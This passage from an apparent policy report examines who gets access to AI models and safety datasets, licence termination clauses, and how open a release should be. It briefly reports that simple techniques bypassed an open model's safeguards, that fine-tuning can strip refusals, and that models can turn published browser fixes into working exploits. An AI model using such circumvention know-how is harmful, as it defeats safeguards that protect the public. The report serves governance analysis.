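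Hurel and colleagues rated how much each type of access could contribute to risks such as theft, tampering and accidental leaks. They rated permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous, because an intruder could use it to remove safeguards or hide harmful behaviour that later users could trigger. Sending prompts and seeing evaluation results were the least dangerous overall, but both still carried some risk. For example, an attacker could learn from evaluation results which defences had failed.

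Stolen login details and accounts that stay open after a project ends made almost every type of access riskier. Some of the most useful protections are therefore ordinary ones, such as logins that expire automatically and a checklist for closing accounts. For more sensitive work, the developer can give evaluators a secure computing environment that prevents them from exporting the weights. The report assigns responsibility for the technical protections to developers, and for the contracts and most of the procedures to developers and evaluators jointly.

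The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements of how often these problems occur. Google supported the project, and a developer has an interest in emphasising the dangers of outside access. But the report also describes the drawbacks of too little access, since evaluators who see only a model's answers can misjudge what caused them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access", but Hurel and colleagues found no agreement on what that means. As of May 2026, developers were still deciding on access case by case.

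Two companies then gave evaluators much closer access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

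OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An evaluator's right to publish without a company veto matters more than slightly deeper access to the model, because the public learns nothing from an evaluator who must stay silent. Even with this right, delays and redactions can weaken a report. A warning about a model is less useful after the model's release, and readers cannot tell whether a redacted paragraph contained a trade secret or an embarrassing finding. Companies could reduce the problem with redactions by letting evaluators state how much they had to remove and whether they agreed with the reasons.

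The comparison with bank examiners is also limited because examiners get their powers from the law, so a bank cannot replace them with more agreeable ones. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, chose their evaluators and agreed to the arrangements voluntarily.

### Who should accredit

A developer knows its own model and can decide quickly who gets access. Anthropic's target for Defense Access is two days. But a developer also has commercial reasons to admit large customers and to keep out rivals or awkward critics. Project Glasswing's launch partners include Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer. Amazon also runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, so its inclusion is not evidence of favouritism, but outsiders cannot check how Anthropic compared it with other candidates.

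A government can check identities more thoroughly than companies can, may have secret information about threats, and can apply one rule to every company. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes statutory thresholds as authoritative but slow and coarse. In June, by contrast, the government acted within days, but it still used a coarse test and gave little explanation.

The same paper recommends that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute or an international standards organisation, set the tiers and govern access to them. Harrington and Vermeulen made a similar recommendation for research access. An independent body could publish its criteria and hear appeals without losing sales, though it would still need outside funding and technical information from developers. A national institute might also not be fully independent of its government.

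Anthropic already accepts certificates from outside bodies as evidence that a tester is competent or an organisation is secure. An independent accreditor could extend this idea by verifying a researcher's identity, training and project once, then issuing a credential that several companies accept. Each company would still decide which safeguards to lift. A mistaken refusal could shut a researcher out of every company that relies on the credential, so the accreditor would need a proper appeals process.

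### Independent, small and foreign researchers

The rules affect applicants differently even when reviewers apply them honestly. An independent researcher can get Anthropic's Defense Access but not Red Team Access, however skilled they are. A small firm can qualify, but one without a public record must wait a year after registering and have at least two certified testers. Meeting these requirements is reasonable evidence of seriousness, but it reflects institutional standing as much as skill or good intentions.

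Cybersecurity programmes also leave out much safety research. An accredited defender can analyse malware with fewer interruptions, but this does not help a researcher studying how a model refuses requests about biological weapons. Researchers in fields with no such programme must work within the public safeguards, use a downloadable model or persuade a company to make a private arrangement.

Honest foreign researchers may lose access because of the country they work in, and they cannot fix this with better evidence. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company considers an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that the organisation could be compelled to hand over its access. This risk is real where a government can give secret orders to a university. Anthropic is similarly cautious about organisations that mainly serve military,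 intelligence or police customers.

The June directive was broader still, because it covered foreign nationals wherever they lived. A foreign researcher at a US university could have passed every check on their identity, employer and purpose but still been ineligible. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality. If companies make these controls permanent, they will find it easier to exclude foreign researchers the next time a government asks.

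Companies could show how serious these effects are by publishing how many applications they accept and refuse, broken down by country, type of applicant and reason. The figures would show whether independent researchers are refused more often than large firms and whether reapplying helps, though not whether each decision was right.

### Lessons from human genomic data

Scientists have long vetted people for access to sensitive files. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) shares genetic and health data through a database called dbGaP. To apply, a senior researcher describes a project and names the data it needs, and an official at their institution co-signs the application. A committee of NIH staff then checks whether the project fits the uses that study participants consented to.

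Approved researchers may download the data, but they must protect it, keep it within the approved group and not try to identify participants. They normally report on their work and renew their access each year. NIH publishes summaries of approved projects, so outsiders can see who is using the data and why.

| | NIH genomic data | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| What the user receives | Files | Use of a hosted model |
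| Who decides | A committee of agency staff | The company, with the US government for the top tier |
| How reviewers judge the purpose | Against the participants' consent | By the type of security work |
| The employer's part | An official must sign | Individuals can apply alone for the lowest tier |
| Foreign applicants | NIH has barred institutions in some countries, including China, since 2025 | The company considers the legal environment |

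NIH's reviewers have an advantage because participants' consent gives them a written standard. If participants agreed only to cancer research, a study of intelligence does not qualify, whatever the applicant's motives. A company vetting security researchers has to judge intentions, which applicants can misrepresent. NIH's ban on certain countries depends on where an institution is, so, unlike the June directive, it does not exclude a Chinese citizen who works at an American university.

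The genomic scheme is a better model than the cybersecurity programmes for a developer with a dangerous safety dataset, because genomic data and safety datasets are both files that the owner cannot take back once shared. The developer could set the permitted purposes in advance, such as training a filter or testing a defence, and approve named projects rather than give people general access. Applicants would list everyone who may see the data, as on SecureBio's form. Their institution would also sign, making it responsible too, and a yearly renewal would prompt researchers to delete data they no longer need.

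Requiring an institution's signature would exclude independent researchers, as it largely does in genomics. A developer could instead let them run approved experiments on its own computers and take away the results without downloading the data.

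## Termination clauses and withdrawal after release

Vetting lowers the risk of giving someone access, but an approved user may still break the terms, or the developer may learn after release that an artefact is more dangerous than it seemed. Many licences therefore contain a termination clause, but a user whose rights have ended can still run any copy they have. To withdraw an artefact completely, the developer would also have to cut off access and get existing copies deleted.

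### What a developer can take back

| | Dataset | Downloadable weights | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the legal right | Yes, if the licence allows it | Yes, if the licence allows it | Yes, under the terms of service |
| Cut off access | New downloads only | New downloads only | Yes, at once |
| Get copies deleted | Only if the user cooperates or obeys a court | Only if the user cooperates or obeys a court | Users have no copy of the model, but they keep its answers |

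A developer can withdraw a hosted model without anyone's help, as Anthropic did when it switched off Fable 5 in June 2026. It can also cut off a single customer. OpenAI, for example, banned a developer's account over a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a US presidential candidate, for a group supporting his campaign (Henderson and Lemley, 2024, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*).

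A developer relies on users to delete their copies of a dataset or a set of weights, and a user may forget a backup or lie. Deleting a dataset also doesn't change the models already trained on it, so a reward model gives the same scores after its preference pairs are deleted. A developer who wants to withdraw a safety dataset must therefore decide whether to demand that users delete those models too.

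### The ImpACT licence for high-risk artefacts

The termination article in AI2's high-risk ImpACT licence lets AI2 end the licence if a user materially breaches any obligation and does not fix the breach within 30 days of written notice. If AI2 ends the licence, the user must stop using the artefact and immediately delete every copy in their possession or control. The article does not require proof of deletion.

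The duties for derivatives are looser. A user whose licence has ended must stop using and sharing any derivative that violates the use restrictions, and must give AI2 information about their derivatives on request. If a laboratory trained a harmless safety filter on a high-risk dataset and then lost its licence because it shared the data, it would have to delete the data, but the article does not explicitly require it to delete the filter. AI2 could argue that the right to use the filter came from the same licence and ended with it. The laboratory's right to keep the filter also depends on whether a model trained on a dataset counts as a derivative, which the licence leaves uncertain.

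AI2 has stronger remedies if the user broke the use restrictions. It may name the user publicly and restrict their access "remotely or otherwise". The licence provides no technical means of disabling a copy on someone's own computer, so remote restriction works only where AI2 still controls access. If the user carries on, AI2 can seek an injunction, a court order to stop. Users agree in advance that such a breach would cause AI2 "irreparable harm" and that its losses may be impossible to measure in money. This helps AI2 because US courts are reluctant to grant an injunction when money would be an adequate remedy.

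These stronger remedies do not cover a simple leak, so the article is weakest against the breach that matters most for a dangerous dataset. Someone who posts a high-risk dataset online breaks the ban on sharing but may not break any restriction on use. AI2 could end the licence and ask a court for an injunction under the general law, but the user would not have agreed to the injunction in advance. The 30-day period is also of little use after a leak, since removing the post does not recover the copies other people have made.

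AI2 also cannot use the article to recall an artefact from someone who has done nothing wrong. It can revise the licence, but the changes do not apply to artefacts already downloaded. If AI2 discovered that a dataset was more dangerous than it had thought, it could only ask careful users to delete their copies.

### The rise and fall of NVIDIA's guardrail clause

Unlike the ImpACT licences, NVIDIA's Open Model License for a time had a rule against weakening a model's safeguards. Over successive versions, NVIDIA added the rule, softened it and then dropped it.

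| Date of text | Licence | If the user weakens a guardrail | Lawsuits that end the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2024 | Open Model License | No rule | Claims that the model or a derivative infringes copyright or patents |
| 28 April 2025 | Open Model License | All rights end automatically | The same |
| 24 October 2025 | Open Model License | All rights end automatically, unless a substantially similar guardrail replaces it | The same |
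| 15 December 2025 | Nemotron Open Model License | No rule | Claims that the model or its outputs infringe |
| 2 April 2026 | Open Model Agreement | No rule | Claims that the model or its outputs infringe |
| In use for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 11 August 2026 | OpenMDW-1.1 | No rule | Claims that the model infringes, unless the user was sued first |

Under NVIDIA's June 2024 text, only an infringement lawsuit ended the licence automatically. The text prohibited unlawful uses, such as illegal surveillance, but only encouraged users to reduce bias and harm. By 28 April 2025, NVIDIA had added a clause ending the rights of anyone who bypassed, disabled or reduced "the efficacy of" a safety guardrail in the model. Unlike AI2, NVIDIA gave users no notice and no time to correct the problem.

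This wording could apply to people who meant no harm. Further training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a company that adapted the model for customer service might have lost its licence without noticing. A researcher who removed the refusals to test a defence would have lost it too.

In October 2025, NVIDIA made an exception for users who had "a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". For example, a hospital could then replace a guardrail that blocked all discussion of overdoses with one that let doctors ask about them. The exception may not have helped a researcher who needed a model with no safeguards. The licence did not say who would decide whether a replacement was similar enough. Because termination was automatic, a user's rights could end without the user or NVIDIA knowing.

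The licence that NVIDIA wrote for its Nemotron models in December 2025 omits the guardrail clause and is "irrevocable", apart from the rule about lawsuits. NVIDIA also dropped a term, present in all three earlier texts, that let it update the licence to comply with laws and regulations and required users to accept the update or stop using the model. NVIDIA's Open Model Agreement, released in April 2026, is nearly identical to the Nemotron licence. Neither text cancels the guardrail clause for people who downloaded other models under the earlier terms.

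In May 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would adopt OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence managed by the Linux Foundation, for future releases in several model families. NVIDIA used it for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in August. The licence lets a person remove every safeguard from the model without losing any rights.

#### The company's reasons

Kari Briski, an NVIDIA vice president, said OpenMDW would help establish "a simpler, more consistent standard for open models" (Linux Foundation, 2026). This explains the choice of a shared licence, but NVIDIA had dropped the guardrail clause from its Nemotron terms five months earlier and does not appear to have said publicly why.

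One possible reason is that customers prefer licences with few conditions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found permissive licences on 61.4% of the 500 models it examined. It also notes that the standard definition of open source rules out restrictions on fields of use. NVIDIA may also have found the clause too vague to apply.

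The rule about lawsuits, by contrast, spread to other developers. In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) submitted OpenMDW-1.1 on behalf of the Linux Foundation to the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences. According to the submission, 19 NVIDIA models use the licence, including Nemotron 3 Ultra, as do models from Arcee AI and Poolside. In a later message, Dolan explained that NVIDIA's original licence had inspired the new version's rule on copyright lawsuits. Model developers face claims over the works they train on, and under the rule, anyone who argues in court that the model is unlawful loses the licence.

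This kind of termination is easy to apply because lawsuits are public, so nobody has to inspect a private computer to detect one. It protects developers from litigation but does nothing to prevent misuse.

#### Llama and other models

Meta's Llama licences serve both purposes. According to Dolan, they terminate if a user brings any of a broad range of intellectual-property claims, including claims about the model's outputs, and they also contain acceptable-use restrictions. When a US government agency asked in 2024 about the risks of open models, Meta pointed to the high-risk uses that its Llama 2 policy prohibited.

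Some developers have changed their minds about use restrictions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) reports that DeepSeek attached them to its V3 model but released R1 under the permissive MIT licence. Stable Diffusion went from restricted terms to an open-source licence and back again. The paper attributes such changes partly to uncertainty about clauses that nobody has standardised or tested in court.

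### Whether copyright covers the artefact

A termination clause is most powerful when the developer owns the copyright in the file, because anyone who copies it without permission then infringes, even if they never accepted the licence. If there is no copyright, people do not need the developer's permission to copy the file, so withdrawing permission may have no effect.

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that model weights are probably not copyrightable in the United States. Copyright requires a human author, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers in a model. The US Copyright Office compares prompting an AI system to instructing a commissioned artist, who decides how to carry out the instructions. Henderson and Lemley think that choosing the training data and methods is similar. US copyright also excludes procedures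 and methods of operation, and weights are largely instructions for a calculation. Copyright may protect the software that runs a model, but users can switch to other software.

Sousa e Silva (2024) gives the best reply in *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, written before Henderson and Lemley's article. Sousa e Silva argues that copyright covers compiled programs, although these too are numbers that people cannot read, and that the people who direct a model's training have high-level control over the result, which could be enough to make them its authors. Henderson and Lemley answer the comparison with programs by pointing out that compiled code translates text that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody writes the weights. Sousa e Silva accepts that the objection that weights are functional is harder to overcome.

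Those who doubt that copyright covers model weights have the stronger argument, but there was still no settled precedent in August 2026. The Turing Way's *Licensing Machine Learning models*, a guide for researchers, reports that many organisations take a calculated risk and assume that it does.

A reward model consists of weights, so the same doubts apply to it. How far copyright protects a safety dataset depends on who wrote it. US copyright can protect a creative selection of material, but not the facts in it or text written entirely by a machine. The Peking group wrote little of the text in BeaverTails, so it could mainly claim copyright in its selection and labelling. A specialist dataset written by human experts would be much easier to protect. A developer in the EU may also be able to rely on a separate database right, which the United States lacks.

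### What a contract adds

Developers can also rely on contracts, which do not require them to own a copyright. In *Shadow Derivatives*, McCabe (2026) calls using contracts to control what AI systems learn a "contractual workaround". US courts usually enforce online terms if the site displays them clearly. Meta and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, meet this standard on their official download pages by making users click to accept the terms.

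Even then, federal copyright law can override a state-law contract claim that would create something too much like a copyright. Lawyers call this pre-emption, and US courts disagree about it. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court held that a simple contract between two parties is different from copyright, and many courts have followed it. In 2022, another appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a song lyrics website that had tried to use its terms of service to stop Google from copying its transcriptions of lyrics it did not own.

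Henderson and Lemley use these cases to judge which AI terms are most likely to survive.

| Term | Chance of surviving pre-emption | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No training of competing models | Lowest | It controls copying and restricts competition |
| No commercial use | Uncertain | It resembles a demand for payment, which courts often allow, but still controls copying |
| No harmful use, such as impersonation | Best | It concerns harm to people more than copying |

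Safety restrictions may therefore have a firmer legal basis than the non-commercial terms that often accompany safety datasets. A ban on sharing would be more vulnerable because it directly concerns copying. NVIDIA's guardrail clause would have been a difficult case because it restricted changes to a model, which is normally a matter for copyright, but for reasons of public safety.

Other laws would have given the guardrail clause little support. The US Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that bypassing an AI model's guardrails, or fine-tuning the model to avoid them, does not break the law against circumventing copyright protection. Henderson and Lemley think that removing a filter from a lawfully possessed model is not hacking under the main US computer-crime statute.

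#### People who received a copy from someone else

The greatest weakness of a contract is that it does not bind people who receive second-hand copies. Suppose a university accepts terms for a high-risk safety dataset, and one of its researchers gives a copy to a friend. The termination clause lets the developer make the university delete its files, but it does not apply to the friend. The developer could sue the friend for copyright infringement if the dataset has enough human authorship, but may have no claim if it consists largely of machine-written answers.

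The same problem arises when people re-upload models without the terms. Henderson and Lemley note that a flow-down duty to pass on the terms does not solve it, because such duties in open-source licences normally depend on copyright. A developer without copyright may still have a claim against the person who failed to pass on the terms, but that is of little use if the person is a hobbyist and thousands of people already have the model.

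### Who can detect a breach

A developer must find a breach before it can respond. With downloaded files, this depends mainly on what users publish.

| Breach | How the developer might learn of it |
|---|---|
| A user uploads the dataset or weights again | By searching public sites |
| A user publishes a model without safeguards | From its description, or by testing it |
| A company uses the artefact in a product | From documentation, a former employee or unusual outputs |
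| Someone trains a harmful model at home | Usually not at all |

When an intermediary hosts a model, commercial breaches of its licence are harder to detect. Yuskeselieva (2026), in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, argues that cloud services preserve the legal duties attached to open-weight models in theory but hide the licences in practice. A company may build on a model without knowing its terms, and the developer may not recognise the model inside the finished product.

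Developers therefore cannot always detect the most harmful breaches. A person who publishes a model with its safeguards removed may advertise it, while someone preparing a crime has strong reason to keep the model private. NVIDIA's automatic termination would have covered both, but NVIDIA could have learned of the private use only by chance.

### Enforcement so far

As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms, and no such case appears to have become public since. Developers had good opportunities to sue. Stable Diffusion's licences prohibited harassment and exploitation, but Stability AI did not sue when people used the model to make sexual images of others without their consent. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the operators of websites that made such images with altered open models, but that case relied on public law,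 not on a termination clause.

Meta came closest to enforcing its rights with its takedown requests after the LLaMA leak, but it gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the requests. These relied on copyright, not on ending a recipient's licence.

The cost of a lawsuit is probably not the only reason for this restraint, because some of these developers are among the world's largest companies. Henderson and Lemley suggest that many also fear a bad precedent. AI companies collect training data from websites whose terms may forbid it, so a court ruling that strengthened online terms could help those websites' owners sue them. A ruling against the developer would instead show every other user that the terms were weak.

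A termination clause may still influence companies even if it never reaches a court. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, says the licence is often the first legal issue to consider when choosing an open-weight model. The guide is evidence that lawyers take the terms seriously, but it does not show how often companies change their plans because of them. Henderson and Lemley themselves accept that some narrow terms could be enforceable against a user who clearly agreed to them.

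They would prefer legislators to ban harmful uses directly, because a statute applies to everyone and does not depend on a company's willingness to sue. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, tries to combine the two approaches. It requires developers of certain AI systems to include hidden markers in generated content and to bind licensees by contract to preserve this function. If a developer learns that a licensee has disabled it, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system.

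This resembles NVIDIA's guardrail clause, but here both the law and the licence require the licensee to stop. A licensee therefore could not escape the duty just by showing that copyright does not cover the weights. But the deadline starts only when the developer discovers the change, so a licensee who disables the markers on a private computer may never receive a notice.

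## Deciding how open a release should be

A developer can rarely get a released file back, so its main decision comes before release. Advocates of openness and of restriction both accept that copies are permanent and that people can remove a model's safeguards. They disagree about how much one more release adds to misuse and who should have to supply the evidence.

### Alignment data as a shared good

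An early case for sharing safety data came from Anthropic, which keeps its models' weights private. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how the company trained an assistant on people's comparisons of answers. They acknowledge that they benefited from other groups' public data, including OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, and hope that releasing such datasets "can be a standard practice" among safety researchers. One section is titled "Alignment Data as a Public Good". Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for anyone else.

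Preference pairs are expensive to collect but almost free to copy. If every laboratory keeps its own pairs private, each must pay annotators for similar judgements. Secrecy also hinders developers more than misusers, because misusers need far fewer examples.

Releasing only the harmless-looking part of the data could make things worse. When the paper by Bai and colleagues appeared, Anthropic had published its helpfulness comparisons and promised the harmlessness comparisons for later. The paper reported that models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on both kinds of data. A developer who shares only the helpfulness data therefore helps others build capable assistants without helping them make those assistants safe.

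Outsiders also need to know how a developer collected its data. Anthropic's crowd workers chose the more harmful of two answers at each step of a conversation, so the conversations got worse as they went on. Nobody could have worked this out from the finished model. Bai and colleagues judged the method useful for exploring bad behaviour but probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour, and they warned other developers about it.

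The WildJailbreak paper criticizes leading developers for keeping their safety training data closed even when they published weights. Similarly, Casper and colleagues argue that the field needs openness about methods and evaluations, as well as weights, to develop a science of managing open models.

Outsiders build on released safety material, and the benefits can accumulate over several projects. OpenAI's summary comparisons helped Anthropic in 2022, and prompts from Anthropic's public datasets went into WildGuardMix in 2024. Ai2 then used WildGuardMix to train its filter against jailbreaks. Other researchers have used the Peking group's reward and cost models to develop and test a new training method. However, nobody appears to have measured how much safer released material has made the models that people use.

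A public good can still come with conditions on access. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) treats openness as a matter of degree. In a foreword, Asian Development Bank officials warn that requiring training data and weights to be fully open could lead to misuse that undermines the public interest. The argument for treating a release as a public good is therefore strongest for general safety data, which many laboratories need but people seeking to misuse AI do not.

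### Openness only after evidence of safety

In *Beyond the Binary*, written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that developers should publish an advanced model's weights only when credible evidence shows that the risks can be mitigated. They do not want to withdraw existing models, and they expect open access to remain appropriate for most systems.

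Özcan and colleagues reason that a developer who waits too long can still publish the model later, but one who publishes too early cannot undo it. They add that the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety, because models keep improving and nobody systematically checks for dangerous abilities before release. People might learn that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it.

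They also object to letting each company judge its own model. Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as potentially able to help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek released R1 for download with few constraints, although an updated version of R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks.

Özcan and colleagues propose that government safety institutes develop thresholds for specific threats. Models below the thresholds could be open. If a model above them is still valuable to science, the developer could let verified researchers download it, as biomedical databases do with their data, or let researchers use it in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier. Most of the world would then go without them, which Özcan and colleagues accept may be the safest course.

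The DeepSeek example partly weakens Özcan and colleagues' argument. If R1 gave people the same dangerous help as Opus 4, withholding Opus 4 protected less than it seemed to. They acknowledge that the benchmarks do not match Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests, so nobody can tell from these scores whether R1 gave the same help.

Deciding what counts as credible evidence is harder. No test can prove that nobody will find a harmful use for a model. A strict standard could therefore block every release, but developers could release anything if they judged themselves by a loose one. The report suggests safety cases, in which a developer makes precise claims about a system and supports each with evidence. Outsiders could then see the developer's assumptions, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

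Later tests support their complaint about uneven safety practices. The nonprofit SaferAI found that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biology tasks, and that it refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Estimating marginal risk

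Both positions depend on marginal risk, the misuse that a release adds beyond what people can already do. To estimate it, a developer describes a specific threat, finds out how people could carry it out without the release, and considers the defences they would face. The marginal risk is the extra harm that those defences would not prevent.

GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model with open weights, shows how this works. A threat specific enough to assess, unlike "cyberattacks", is that criminals study security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser have published but not yet sent to users, then attack people who still have the old version. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page listing the research group's work on the subject, includes an October 2026 test of this threat. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

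The next step is to compare this with what attackers could do without GLM-5.3. Skilled people could already study a fix and work out the flaw behind it, and older open models might do some of the same work. The $1,000 figure is the cost of an attack with GLM-5.3, but marginal risk depends on how much more an attack would cost, or how much less often it would work, without the model.

Defences reduce the harm further. Firefox's makers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, and an attacker also has to get victims to visit a malicious website. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, uses the same Firefox test to point out that finding a way to exploit a flaw is only one stage of an attack.

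The added harm from a release is the damage from attacks that would have failed or never happened without it, minus the damage that defenders prevent with the same model. No one has published a figure for GLM-5.3, and informed people disagree about how large the added harm is likely to be.

Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. The bypass rate measures how easily people can get help from a model, not how much damage they do with it. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that the model can benefit defenders.

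Lambert argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Claude Mythos had leaked as an open model in April. He expected more security incidents but not a new level of danger, and noted that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. In late October, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, he largely kept this view but admitted he was nervous about it. The evidence is too thin to settle the matter, because a month or two is a short time to observe harm, and disclosing a flaw does not establish whether attackers have used it or which model helped them.

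Marginal risk can also mislead when developers assess one release at a time. Suppose each new open model makes a certain attack succeed 10% more often than the one before. Each increase looks minor, but after ten releases the attack succeeds about 2.6 times as often. Developers should therefore compare a new model both with its latest rival and with what was available on a fixed earlier date.

Recent tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) show why both comparisons matter. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that open models have become more capable at cybersecurity, while their gap with closed models has broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's marginal risk over other open models may be modest, even though open models as a group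 have become much better at attacks.

### How much time a restriction buys

If another developer will publish an equivalent model in three months, withholding a model prevents three months of misuse at most. The value of a restriction therefore depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, matched each open model with the first public closed model to reach the same score on an index that combines many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

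Kimi's gap had been 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. Any single figure for the gap therefore depends on whether it is measured just before or just after a release.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 performed at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had used earlier open models to estimate a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

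| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |

How far behind open models appear to be depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put them four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. One possible reason is that developers can prepare their models for public tests, deliberately or by accident. If so, the three-month figure understates the real gap.

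A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. The US standards agency NIST reports a test in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. An attacker who must complete every step gains little from a model that usually stops halfway. But an open model may be much cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the same attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the older Claude models it resembled.

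All these estimates measure how old the abilities of today's open models are, but a developer deciding whether to withhold a new model needs to know when an open model will match it. AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Raschka also points out that companies may have had models at a given level long before they released one.

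#### Using the delay

Project Glasswing provides the best evidence of what delaying a release can achieve. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, and by late September Fasano and colleagues considered GLM-5.3 similarly capable. The defenders therefore had a head start of about five months, during which they found thousands of vulnerabilities.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that it is no longer possible to keep such abilities from malicious people. Uren attributes the same belief to the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This is a good reason not to expect permanent protection, but the Glasswing discoveries show that a few months of protection still has value.

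Delaying a release achieves little unless someone uses the time well. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported in August that Z.ai was holding back GLM-5.3's weights while it completed safety work. Fasano and colleagues still got past the released model's safeguards with simple techniques.

Nobody appears to have published similar estimates for datasets or reward models. Restricting a general safety dataset would delay little misuse because close substitutes already exist. A specialist dataset could take others years to reproduce because it depends on scarce experts. In either case, a leak would end the delay early, as happened when Meta's LLaMA leaked.

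### A worked decision

A simple rule combines these considerations. Let $M$ be the misuse that a restriction prevents each month, $T$ the number of months before an equivalent becomes available, and $V$ the research and defensive value that the restriction destroys. The developer should restrict the artefact if

$$M \times T > V$$

**All the numbers in this illustration are invented.** They share one scale, on which preventing one point of harm offsets losing one point of benefit.

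| Artefact | $M$ | $T$ | Misuse prevented | $V$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General red-team dataset | 1 | 6 | 6 | 20 | Release |
| Reward model based on a public model | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 10 | Release |
| Frontier aligned model | 20 | 3 | 60 | 100 | Release |

A red-team dataset is a safety dataset of attempts to provoke harmful answers. Its monthly misuse, $M$, is low here because people can remove a model's refusals without it, and its value is fairly high because many laboratories would train on it. The decision depends mainly on what the data contains. If it included expert knowledge that was hard to find elsewhere, $M$ might be 5 instead of 1. Restricting the dataset would then prevent 30 points of misuse and give up 20 points of value, so the developer should restrict it.

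The result for the reward model depends heavily on the assumption that it was adapted from a public language model. If the developer had built it from a secret frontier model, publishing it could reveal much of that model's ability. With $M$ raised to 20, the same as for the frontier model, restricting the release would prevent 60 points of misuse and lose 10 points of value.

Whether to restrict the frontier model depends on the delay. A delay of three months, roughly the current lag in general ability, prevents 60 points of misuse, which is less than the 100 points of lost value. If the main threat is cyberattacks, a delay of 6.5 months is more realistic. That would prevent 130 points of misuse, so the developer should restrict the model.

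This result assumes that a longer restriction loses no more value than a short one. If researchers instead lose 33 points of value every month, they lose about 215 points over 6.5 months, and release is better. When harm and lost value both grow steadily, $T$ cancels out and the decision depends only on which grows faster. The length of the delay can change the decision only if some losses or benefits do not grow with time. Repairs made during a head start are an example, because they keep protecting people after the restriction ends.

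#### When the harm is uncertain

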